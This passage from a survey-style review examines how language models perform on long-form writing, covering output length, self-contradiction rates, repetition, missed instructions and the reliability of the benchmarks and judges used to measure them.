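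| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2 |

He and colleagues conclude that no current model can write text that is both long and good, but their results can't show this for the models of 2026. Their paper is from May 2026, but most of the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and half are small. The results also depend on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done well on Bai and colleagues' requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words, so 176 words can't be the most it could write, and something about the request for 100 numbered chapters evidently made it stop early.

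Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has the lowest volatility in the table. He et al. call this "pseudo-stability", meaning that a model that always fails in the same way looks reliable. They demonstrate it by running an unmodified base model ten times on prompts from HelloBench, an older set of long writing tasks. The model averaged 913 words when the target was 16,000, with a standard deviation of 174, and 870 when the target was 2,000. Its lengths were fairly steady because it stopped at around 900 words whatever the target.

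Mean length accuracy has the opposite weakness. A model that writes 10,000 words on half its runs and 30,000 on the other half gets a perfect score for a 20,000-word target without ever coming close to it, so we need both numbers.

### What goes wrong in the middle of a text

When asked for up to 50 sections, the models in VOLTBench failed about half the time, and above 50 they all failed. Often they stopped early, sometimes with a closing remark to the user after ten of forty sections. In other cases they skipped ahead. Qwen2.5-7B was asked for a diary of forty days but wrote a fantasy story instead. After chapter 10 it jumped to chapter 40 and wrote that the work was finished, so a program that checked only for the last chapter would have accepted it.

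He and colleagues looked for signs of these failures in the models' attention. When a language model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on the result. He and colleagues tracked the average weight on the part of the prompt that states the requirements. For the token at step $t$, in a model with $K$ layers, this is

$$\bar{\alpha}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(k,t)}$$

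where $C$ is the set of prompt tokens that state the requirements and $a_j^{(k,t)}$ is the weight that layer $k$ puts on token $j$.

In a successful stretch of text, this number jumps at the start of each new section, as if the model were processing the instructions again before continuing. The pattern broke down in two ways, which He and colleagues call attention collapse and attention instability. In attention collapse, seen in Qwen2.5-3B, the jumps continued for about 1,500 tokens, then the attention fell to almost nothing, after which the text became repetitive. In attention instability, seen in Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually large spike appeared around token 750, just before the model skipped to the last section.

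He and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations, with good reason. If the jumps accompany section headings, they will disappear whenever a model stops writing headings for any reason. The spike before a skipped section is more interesting because it comes before the error, but it could equally mean that the model has already begun to move to the last section.

Even when Qwen2.5-7B always picked the most probable token, it wrote only 445 words and about 10 of the 100 sections, so bad luck in sampling does not explain the shortfall.

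### Making a model continue

The most direct way to get a longer text is to prevent the model from picking the end token. GLoBo, a method from He and colleagues, does this by adjusting the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, without changing the model itself. It blocks the end token, along with closing phrases such as "I hope these", until the last section has begun. Once a section has reached its target length and a sentence or paragraph ends, GLoBo raises the scores of the tokens that begin the next section's title. If no sentence or paragraph ends within about 100 tokens, it raises them anyway.

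On the 100-section task, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 445 words without GLoBo and 15,651 with it, about 35 times as many. Its volatility fell only from 17% to 14%, and its mean length accuracy with GLoBo was 78%. The paper's abstract reports 148% more words and 69% less volatility than the base model, but those percentages are relative to LongWriter-8B. The abstract therefore greatly understates the gain in length over the base model and greatly overstates the gain in stability.

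The longer texts also weren't noticeably worse by the paper's measures. A model judge gave the stories 86.7% both with and without GLoBo, but this is a weak comparison because the unmodified model's stories were so short. The method's effect on other models is less clear. An appendix reports improvements for three more, but its figures conflict with the main results. For Llama 3.1 8B without GLoBo on the 100-section task, the appendix reports a mean length accuracy of 48.3%, and the main results report 1.7%.

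GLoBo shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can keep writing for far longer than it does by default. But GLoBo needs access to the model's scores at every step, which people using a model through a chat window don't have.

### Newer models

By late 2025, some models had largely overcome the earlier limit on output length, but others hadn't. Li and colleagues asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words in ConStory-Bench. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929, both within the requested range. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, averaged 6,237, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5,091 or Grok 4 at 2,765. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1,241. General ability doesn't determine how much a model writes, since Grok 4 was one of the strongest models of its year.

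Some models may write less by default. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), models gave arguments on 28 topics in at most 1,000 words. Grok 4 again wrote much less than Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging 280 words to Claude's 881, though both followed the instruction because 1,000 words was a cap, not a target. Under caps of 50 to 200 words, the models' lengths followed the cap closely.

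Wan and Chen asked two models from 2026 for 10,000 words, using direct generation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length on 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%.

Retrying seems to work well. Wan and Chen needed an average of 1.9 calls per accepted story from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.3 from GPT-5.6 Luna. If every attempt by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a 21% chance of success, an accepted story would take almost five calls. Either later attempts did much better than first ones, perhaps because the model was told how far off it had been, or the average leaves out prompts that never produced an acceptable story.

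These rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose output limits allow a text ten times as long. They also cover only one length.

Models also miss shorter targets. Wan and Chen's own system writes one chapter at a time, counts the words, and sends any chapter that is more than 20% off target back to the model with its actual length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed about two drafts per chapter, whether the target was 1,000 words or 2,500. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 1.6 drafts per chapter when the target was about 1,000 words and 1.1 when it was about 2,500. Luna's accepted 10,000-word stories ran 12% over target on average, and its 100,000-word novels, which were made of the longer chapters, came out 5% under.

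## How contradictions build up as a text grows

A model that reaches its target length may still contradict itself. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues' set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They had a model write the prompts from stories and plots in seven public datasets. In 751 of the prompts, the model being tested gets only a minimal plot, such as a dog with pancreatitis who has to give up table scraps. In another 432 it has to continue an opening, in 422 it has to expand an outline, and in 395 it has to write the middle of a story whose beginning and ending are fixed.

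Each model wrote a story for every prompt, apart from some refusals, and the ConStory checker counted the contradictions. The models below are from 2025, except GPT-4o, which is from 2024. LongWriter-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning to write long texts.

| Model | Average words | Contradictions per story | Error density (per 10,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
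| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2,447 | 0.28 | 1.355 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both average about one contradiction for every eleven stories. But GPT-5's stories are seven times as long, so it makes about a sixth as many contradictions in the same length of text. The true numbers are probably higher for every model, since the checker misses many contradictions.

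Two of the checker's five categories, factual detail (such as names, appearances and numbers) and timeline and plot, account for 70% to 89% of the contradictions of every model in the table. They also lead in newer models. When Wan and Chen had two such models write 10,000-word stories in one call, these categories made up 65% of the contradictions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The most common single type was numbers that don't agree.

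Density also varies with the kind of prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.67 when given only a minimal plot and 0.39 to 0.50 on the other three tasks. Most models show the same pattern, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of inventing a story without prior context. GPT-5 is an exception, with its highest density, 0.19, when the prompt fixed both the beginning and the ending.

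### More contradictions per story, or more per page

Li and colleagues report that the number of contradictions grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. The rate of contradictions per word therefore stays about the same, so the finding doesn't show that models get less consistent as they go on. Suppose two models each make one contradiction in 5,000 words. At 10,000 words, the first will have made two if its contradictions grow in proportion to length, while the second will have made four if its contradictions grow with the square of the length.

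| Story length | First model: contradictions | First model: density | Second model: contradictions | Second model: density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 words | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 20,000 words | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

The first model's 20,000-word story contains four times as many contradictions as its 5,000-word story, but no more per page. Only the second model gets worse as its stories get longer. Li and colleagues report that contradictions grow in proportion to length, which would make current models resemble the first.

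They support this with correlations between length and the number of contradictions, 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The correlation doesn't measure how steep the line is, so DeepSeek's higher figure doesn't mean that its stories gain contradictions faster as they get longer.

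The 0.973 also almost certainly describes averages for groups of stories of similar length, which the accompanying chart plots. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual stories. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 0.15 contradictions per story, so most of its stories had none, and individual stories could hardly fall that close to a rising line.

More importantly, we can't use a high correlation to distinguish between the two models in the example. If contradictions grew with the square of the length, and we measured them at 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 words, their correlation with length would still be 0.975.

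Another problem is that every prompt asked for about the same length, so the short stories are the ones the model ended early. These may differ from the long ones in other ways, such as having simpler plots.

A better test is to ask for different lengths from the same prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, did this with 20 ConStory-Bench prompts and minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. ConWriter is a system for preventing contradictions, but they also tested models without it. These are the error densities for three models from 2026:

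| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The average density of contradictions hardly changes with length. Six older models had a lower density at 12,000 words than at 3,000, including GPT-5, which went from 0.31 to 0.20. Li, Yang and colleagues describe length as a general risk factor, but that is much truer of the number of contradictions in a story than of their density.

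With only 20 stories per length, these figures are very noisy. The 0.17 for Qwen3.5-Plus comes from a single contradiction across all 20 stories. The checker may also miss a larger share of contradictions in longer stories, which would hide a rise. Although the study calls this direct generation, it reports an average of 10 to 27 calls per story, so the models probably didn't write each story in one attempt. The results are good evidence against a steep rise in density between 3,000 and 12,000 words, but they can't exclude a small one.

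### Why the density might be expected to rise

Wan and Chen's argument, that the burden of staying consistent grows faster than length because each new passage has to fit with all the earlier ones, predicts something different. In the simplest version, a story contains $n$ facts, and any two of them have the same small probability $q$ of conflicting. The expected number of contradictions is then

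$$E = q \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If the number of facts is proportional to length, doubling the length roughly quadruples the contradictions and doubles their density.

The weak point is the assumption that any two facts are equally likely to conflict, since most pairs have little to do with each other. A longer story also tends to move on to new places and people. If each new fact has to agree with about $k$ earlier ones, however long the story is, then

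$$E \approx q \cdot k \cdot n$$

and the density stays constant. Real stories are probably somewhere in between. A main character's history keeps growing, while an inn where she spent one night stops mattering.

Density could rise even with a constant $k$ if $q$ increased with distance. That could happen if a model used a fact from 50,000 words earlier less reliably than one from the previous page.

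The number of contradictions doesn't grow nearly as fast as the number of pairs of facts. If it did, as the simplest version of the argument assumes, density would quadruple between 3,000 and 12,000 words and rise tenfold between 10,000 and 100,000. Density came nowhere near quadrupling in the *ConWriter* tests. In Wan and Chen's tests of systems that write chapter by chapter, it rose by less than half between 10,000 and 100,000 words, although those systems carry notes forward to prevent contradictions. The argument may still be right that a longer story gives a writer more to keep track of.

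Contradictions also occur in texts too short for memory to be much of a problem. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, had models from 2024 write modern versions of 207 classic tales, all under 1,200 words. Another model flagged continuity errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of the versions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o mini. The checking model was right only about three quarters of the time on a test with known answers, so some of these are false alarms, but false alarms alone would not obviously explain such a large difference between the originals and the new versions.

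In one of the fairy-tale summaries from the same study, a dragon is in a year-long sleep and then chases the prince, because the summary leaves out the part where the dragon's brothers wake him. In some modern versions, a horse talks to its owner and nobody is surprised, which worked in the fairy tale but doesn't fit the new setting. A model can make either mistake without losing information from thousands of words earlier.

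### Where in a story contradictions appear

For each contradiction, Li and colleagues recorded where the story establishes the original fact and where the conflicting passage appears, as percentages of the story's length. These are the averages for seven types.

| Type of contradiction | Original fact | Conflicting passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Dates and seasons (absolute time) | 23% | 49% | 30% |
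| Characters' memories | 22% | 38% | 25% |
| Numbers | 23% | 41% | 24% |
| Rules of the story's world | 24% | 39% | 23% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% |
| Narrative perspective | 14% | 12% | 5% |

The gap can be larger than the difference between the two positions because it is measured regardless of which passage comes first, and the checker sometimes lists the later passage as the original fact.

Contradictions in geography and dates span the longest distances, with about 3,000 words between the two conflicting passages in a 10,000-word story. Contradictions in perspective are mostly local, as when a story switches from "I" to "he" within a paragraph. A model could catch many of those by rereading the last page, but it would need a reliable record of the whole story to notice that a city's location has changed.

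Li and colleagues say that most contradictions appear between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, though the averages in their table are mostly a little earlier. Once pairs listed in the wrong order are corrected, the later passage in each pair is on average 40% to 51% of the way through for every type of contradiction except perspective, where it is much earlier. By comparison, the average would be two thirds of the way through if any two facts in a story were equally likely to conflict, and halfway through if the model made contradictions at a constant rate.

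So contradictions don't cluster towards the end, as they would if each new passage were harder to keep consistent than the last. This may be because endings introduce fewer new facts. Or the checker may examine the later parts of a story less thoroughly, in which case the positions of the contradictions it finds depend more on the checker than on the writing.

The average positions for individual models are less reliable. GPT-5's conflicting dates appear 91% of the way through a story on average, but all its stories together contained only about 180 detected contradictions, spread over 19 types.

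### Whether models lose track of the middle

A common explanation for contradictions is that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at its beginning or end. This effect is called "lost in the middle", after a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues on how models find answers in long prompts.

Models tend to forget facts in the middle of the text they have read so far, which is different from the middle of the finished story, where contradictions tend to appear. Suppose a model writes a conflicting date 49% of the way through a story, and the original date was at 23%. The original date is then just under halfway through the existing text. This fits the explanation that the model forgot the date because of its position, but facts chosen at random would also be halfway through on average. Testing the explanation would require comparing the positions of facts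 that models contradict with those of facts they later repeat correctly.

The effect seems less general than its name suggests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which some models favoured the beginning of a text and others the end, and the bias changed with the task and the length of the text. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested instructions at five positions in the files that guide AI programming tools. Models followed instructions in the middle about as well as the rest, though the test could have missed a small difference.

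A later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), traces the effect to training. Training on tasks that require recalling distant information made models favour the beginning, training on tasks that mostly require recent information made them favour the end, and training on both produced the dip in the middle. On this account, the information in the middle is still available to the model. That is consistent with Wan and Chen's test of their judge, in which the judge found every planted contradiction, even when the earlier statement was in the middle of a long story.

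However, the judge had instructions to look for contradictions, and the planted statements were conspicuous. A model writing chapter 30 has to recognise unprompted that a detail from chapter 12 matters. It may also have to combine several details, for example to work out that a character can't have reached the coast by Tuesday. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) cites NoCha, a 2024 test in which models judged claims about novels. They averaged 59.8% on claims checkable against a single sentence and 41.6% on claims that required reasoning about the whole book. The models are old, but the result suggests that combining facts from different places may be a bigger problem than the position of any single fact.

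### Signs that accompany contradictions

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that could warn of a contradiction while a model is writing. One is the model's uncertainty about the next token, which they measure as entropy. If the most likely next tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is 0 bits when the model is certain, 1 bit when it is split evenly between two tokens and 2 bits when it is split evenly among four. One study of two fairly small open models compared the average entropy of passages containing contradictions with that of the whole text.

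| Model | Whole text | Passages with contradictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.144 bits | 1.281 bits | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.073 bits | 1.280 bits | +19% |

Li and colleagues conclude that these models make more wrong choices when they are more uncertain, and suggest that a writing system should check its work whenever entropy passes a threshold. But uncertainty may not be what causes the contradictions. The checker looks for names, numbers, dates and descriptions, which are also places where many tokens could come next. When a story first mentions a character's eyes, "blue", "green" and "brown" may all be likely, so entropy is high even though there is no earlier mention to contradict. Passages full of such details would have higher entropy than the average passage even if every detail were correct.

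A fairer test would compare entropy at second mentions that match the first with entropy at second mentions that don't. If entropy were higher at the mismatches, it would be a useful warning, though not proof of a cause. Without that comparison, an entropy threshold might mostly stop the model at ordinary descriptions.

Different kinds of contradiction also tend to occur in the same stories. Factual errors correlate with errors in characterisation (0.30), the story's world (0.26) and the timeline (0.18), while errors of style are almost unrelated to the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that the related kinds share causes. But the correlations were calculated across stories of different lengths from different models. Longer stories, and stories by weaker models, would tend to contain more contradictions of several kinds even if each kind had a separate cause.

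## Repetition, missed instructions and thin content in longer texts

A long text can be free of contradictions and still answer the request poorly. A diary covering a year might leave out the wedding the user wanted in August, describe nearly the same walk on the beach forty times, or give each week one vague sentence. A contradiction checker would not detect any of these faults, because no two passages conflict.

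### Required events at set points in a text

*LongGenBench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models of 2024 could put required events in the right places in a long text. The model has to write a diary or a year of menus, or describe a skyscraper or a city district, one entry at a time. The shorter setting aims for about 16,000 tokens, with an entry for each week of the year, each of 100 floors or each block of a 10 by 10 grid. The longer one aims for 32,000, with an entry for each day, each of 300 or more floors or each block of a 19 by 19 grid.

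Every prompt also says what some of the entries must contain, using three kinds of instruction:

- Five single instructions, each for one entry. Floor 34 must have an aerial gym, for example.
- One range instruction, for a run of entries. Floors 1 to 9 must be a shopping mall.
- One periodic instruction, for entries at regular intervals. From floor 20, every tenth floor must have a small garden.

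A program picks random positions in the text for the required events. It then splits the model's answer into entries and finds the ones that an instruction applies to. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, judges whether each of these entries follows the instruction. In the preprint of *LongGenbench*, Wu, Hee and colleagues (2024) labelled 500 entries by hand to check these judgements.

The results depend on three numbers:

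$$C = \frac{\text{entries written}}{\text{entries requested}}, \qquad F_w = \frac{\text{required events present}}{\text{entries written that needed one}}, \qquad F_a = \frac{\text{required events present}}{\text{all entries that needed one}}$$

Suppose 20 of a skyscraper's 100 floors need a particular feature. A model describes 60 floors, including 12 of those 20, and gets 6 of the 12 right. Then $C$ is 60%, $F_w$ is 50% and $F_a$ is 30%. The benchmark's overall score is $C \times F_a$, or 18%, which penalises the missing floors twice because they lower both $C$ and $F_a$.

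| Model | $C$ at 16K | $F_w$ at 16K | $F_a$ at 16K | $C$ at 32K | $F_w$ at 32K | $F_a$ at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 35% | 33% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 34% | 29% | 63% | 43% | 26% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 83% | 34% | 27% | 61% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94% | 30% | 27% | 66% | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 43% | 24% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 23% | 22% | 78% | 29% | 21% |
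| LongWriter-8B | 46% | 33% | 14% | 35% | 36% | 11% |

The two OpenAI models have no results at 32K tokens because they could write at most 16K. No model included more than about a third of the required events, even in the shorter setting. GPT-4o often wrote a few sample entries and then stopped.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models follow instructions less well as their texts get longer. Their chart shows accuracy declining along the text, markedly so after about 4,000 tokens, and continuing to fall towards 16,000. But the table doesn't fit this conclusion very well. Every model they tested at both lengths had a higher $F_w$ in the longer setting, which means that a larger share of the entries it wrote contained the required event. $F_a$ fell because more entries were missing. If the chart counts missing entries as failures, much of the decline could come from models that stopped early.

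Other explanations could also reconcile the two results. A model that stops partway through a 361-block city has written mostly early blocks, which may be the ones it handles best. Some models also wrote only the entries that had instructions and skipped the rest, which would raise $F_w$. Either way, the benchmark gives much stronger evidence that the models of 2024 left out entries than that they missed instructions.

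If the models did forget the instructions, the "lost in the middle" effect isn't an obvious explanation, because the instructions all come within the first 500 tokens of the prompt. Some failures may have little to do with length. Models did best on single instructions, slightly worse on ranges and much worse on periodic instructions. To follow "every four weeks starting from week 10", a model has to calculate that week 34 counts and week 36 doesn't, which it could get wrong in a short text too.

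The scores also depend on how the texts were checked. The preprint and the published version report the same completion rates and word counts, so they probably describe the same texts. Yet Llama 3.1 70B's $F_w$ at 16K is 25% in the preprint and 34% in the published version, which is enough to move it from behind Mixtral to ahead of it on $F_a$.

### How repetition builds up

Wu and colleagues reported that about 45% of the long outputs in LongGenBench were significantly repetitive. Diary entries from different months and places described much the same events. In a San Francisco diary, the temperature stayed between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius even in December.

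Repetition can make further repetition more likely, because a model predicts each token from the text before it and has learned from ordinary writing that a phrase that has occurred once is more likely than average to occur again. Suppose a diary's first entry ends with "I went to bed grateful", and the model gives that sentence a 5% chance of ending the second entry too. If the sentence does appear there, the model has two examples to follow, and the chance for the third entry might be 20%. After a few more repetitions, it could be 90%. These numbers are invented, but the increase is typical. In a longer text, there are more places for such a loop to start.

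Wu and colleagues always took the most probable token, so once another copy of the repeated text became the most probable continuation, chance couldn't break the loop. Random sampling sometimes picks a different token, so the 45% figure might overstate how much the same models repeat themselves in ordinary use.

A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Wu and colleagues had little success with it. A penalty on tokens can stop a model from copying a sentence, but not from repeating an event in slightly different words, such as the diarist meeting a friend at a café every week. It also penalises names, which have to recur.

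The usual way to measure repetition has a similar blind spot. It counts the sequences of $n$ words in a text and calculates what share of them are duplicates:

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

"The sun was warm and the sun was bright" has eight two-word sequences, six of them different, so its $\text{rep}_2$ is 25%. This measure is easy to compute but misses paraphrase. It also rises with length even in good writing, because any long text reuses phrases like "at the end of". A fair comparison of a short text and a long one must therefore use windows of equal size, as with error density.

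Predictability is an even less reliable guide. To show that LongWriter's texts hung together, Bai and colleagues had two other models predict them token by token and calculated the average surprise up to each position $t$:

$$\text{NLL}(t) = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The average prediction loss fell as the texts went on, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that later passages depended on earlier ones. A repetitive text would produce the same fall, because a passage that copies an earlier one also depends on it and is very easy to predict.

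Writing a text in separate calls can add a milder kind of repetition than loops. Bai and colleagues noticed that texts from AgentWrite, their outlining system, sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often contained summaries. This probably happens because the model writes each section as a small essay with its own ending.

### Quality scores and thin content

Bai and colleagues also scored quality separately for each of the four length bands in their benchmark, which has 120 writing requests, half in English and half in Chinese. The table shows quality scores out of 100 for models from 2024, and the last column gives the length score for the longest band.

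| Model | Under 500 words | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 | Length score, over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 85.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4 | 93.1 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 76.6 | 64.5 | 57.1 | 0 |
| LongWriter-8B | 82.2 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| LongWriter-9B, with preference training | 88.2 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 81.6 | 90.3 |

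GPT-4o's quality fell by nine points from the shortest band to the longest, but this is weak evidence that writing at length lowers quality, because its length score of 5.6 shows that the judge was mainly scoring short texts. The two LongWriter models did write at length, and their quality fell less, by two and seven points.

GPT-4o's scores more likely dropped because its answers were too thin for their subjects. "Breadth and depth" was one of the judge's six criteria, and a 1,500-word answer to a request for a 10,000-word monograph is likely to score low on it. Bai and colleagues' training experiment supports this explanation. When they added long examples to a model's training data, its quality scores improved mainly in breadth and depth, which rose by 18 points.

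The length bands also contain different requests, and the longest has only 27. Academic and literary pieces may be harder to write well than short posts.

### Requests that grow with the text

LongWeave comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because it sets the same kinds of task at every target length, with more material in the longer ones. Besides the invented biographies, its tasks include writing a news article that includes a given set of facts, answering questions about a sales table in a report, and repairing a computer program. Xiao and colleagues gave each model 200 prompts per task at each length. The scores below are averages over all seven tasks.

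| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning text | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.8 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| LongWriter-9B | 24.6 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 18.5 |

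Every model scored lower at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000, partly because some texts were too short to include everything. Some of the drop may also come from difficulty reading the input, since a longer sales report comes with a larger table to analyse. Several tasks hardly resemble prose, such as simulating a machine that changes state at every step. HelloBench, a 2024 benchmark with outputs of similar length, has more open-ended requests and scores the answers with checklists based on expert guidelines. Xiao and colleagues warn that broad checklists can be too vague to verify and that very detailed ones make checking too complicated.

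Xiao and colleagues examined 1,400 answers by Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, for failures. GPT-5 labelled the failures and people checked the labels. In 30% of the failures, the most common kind, the model did the easy parts of a request and ignored the harder requirements. In another 14%, it drifted from its instructions as the text went on, and in 13% it left out facts. Only 17 failures, or 1.4%, were loops or redundant text.

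That is far below the 45% in LongGenBench, although the texts were shorter and the tasks less monotonous than a daily diary. But in 17% of the failures, the model never finished its reasoning, and it often copied large chunks of the input until it had too little room left for the answer. Some of the repetition had therefore moved into the reasoning, which the reader doesn't see.

Longer answers might also be less accurate. A model asked for ten facts about a minor composer can choose the ones it knows best, but it may start guessing if asked for a hundred. Testing this requires measuring both the number of claims and the share that are true at each length, because a model can keep its accuracy high by saying little. LongWeave can't show whether accuracy falls this way, since most of its prompts supply the facts. It does show that models are much better at including supplied facts than at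 working out new ones. The best score, averaged over the four lengths, was 89 for biographies and 36 for sales reports. Invented facts made up 2% of Qwen3-32B's failures, and wrong calculations 10%.

The absolute scores should be treated with some caution because they depend on which model is judging. When Xiao and colleagues had six models judge the same system's news articles, the score ranged from 10 to 29.

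### From the first chapter to the last

EQ-Bench's longform leaderboard ranks models on fiction. Each model plans a story and then writes it in eight turns of about 1,000 words each, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores the story on qualities such as narrative quality and depth of character. *ROMA* (2026), a paper about a system that splits tasks into subtasks, lists leaderboard scores as of February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.8 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.5 79.3, GPT-5.2 74.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 70.6. Much newer models have since replaced all four.

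Three of the four highest-scoring models were Claude models. The judge is also a Claude model and may favour them. The score also depends on prompting. The system in *ROMA* rose from 71.9 to 79.8 after a program rewrote its prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluating the candidates. That gain equals most of the gap between the lowest and highest listed scores, although 79.8 is the best of five runs.

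A single score for a whole story can't show whether the writing got worse as the story went on. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) applies the benchmark's 16 criteria to stories of 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words. It scores each chapter and the complete story, but then averages the scores. A story that fell steadily from 90 to 60 would get about the same chapter average as one that stayed at 75.

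Scores for each chapter are more informative, and two studies that report them found different trends. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) measures how closely each chapter of a book follows its own plan, using 360 prompts. The average was 73% for the first chapter, 65% for the second and 51% for the last one tested. The score drops after chapter 1 because the model plans and writes that chapter directly from the plan for the book, before it plans the other chapters. The later decline is uneven, with individual chapters as low as 37%, and is harder to explain. By then the story may have developed in ways that make the plan awkward to follow.

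In *CreAgentive* (2025), by contrast, a system that writes very long stories scored 8.1 for quality at chapter 20 and 8.2 at chapter 200, while coherence went from 7.9 to 8.0. The results don't contradict each other, because they come from different systems and a chapter can be well written even if it omits what its plan called for. Scores this steady may also mean that the judge can't detect a decline. If chapter 200 retold chapter 40, a judge who looked mainly at the quality of the chapter might not lower the score.

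### What newer models do better

On LongWeave, how much newer models improve on older ones varies with text length, and the pattern differs by family. The newer Qwen models improved at the tasks in general, but least on the longer versions. Qwen3-14B scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-14B at 1,000 tokens but less than three points higher at 8,000, and the gains from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B were almost exactly the same. Llama 4 Maverick shows the opposite pattern. It was only two points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B at 1,000 tokens and 17 points ahead at 8,000, though it is also a much larger model.

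The crude failures, stopping after a few entries and repeating the same sentences until the output limit, have declined the most. Missing a few requirements from a long list has proved harder to fix. This was the largest category of failure for Qwen3-32B in 2025, and the falling plan-following scores of 2026 suggest a similar problem in whole books. LongWeave tested models from early 2025 or before, so we can't tell from it how much of the decline at 8,000 tokens remains in the strongest models of late 2026.

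## Writing section by section from a fixed outline

A model that stops after a few entries, or skips half the requirements in a long request, may do better if it gets the work in pieces from a program. In outline-first writing, the pieces come from a plan that the model writes at the start and then follows. Researchers tried this on stories of about 50 words years before any model could write several thousand, and many current systems still plan first and then write.

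### From one-line premises to detailed outlines

The early plans were very short. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) collected about 300,000 stories and their one-line premises from a Reddit forum. They trained one neural network to invent a premise and another to write a story from it. People compared 400 pairs of 150-word stories and preferred the one written from a premise 67% of the time. The networks that wrote without a premise also had a different design, so the premise may not fully explain the preference.

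The networks tended to ignore the premise, because the next word usually depends far more on the current sentence than on text much further back. Fan and colleagues trained a second network on top of the first to counteract this. Getting a model to follow its own plan is still a problem.

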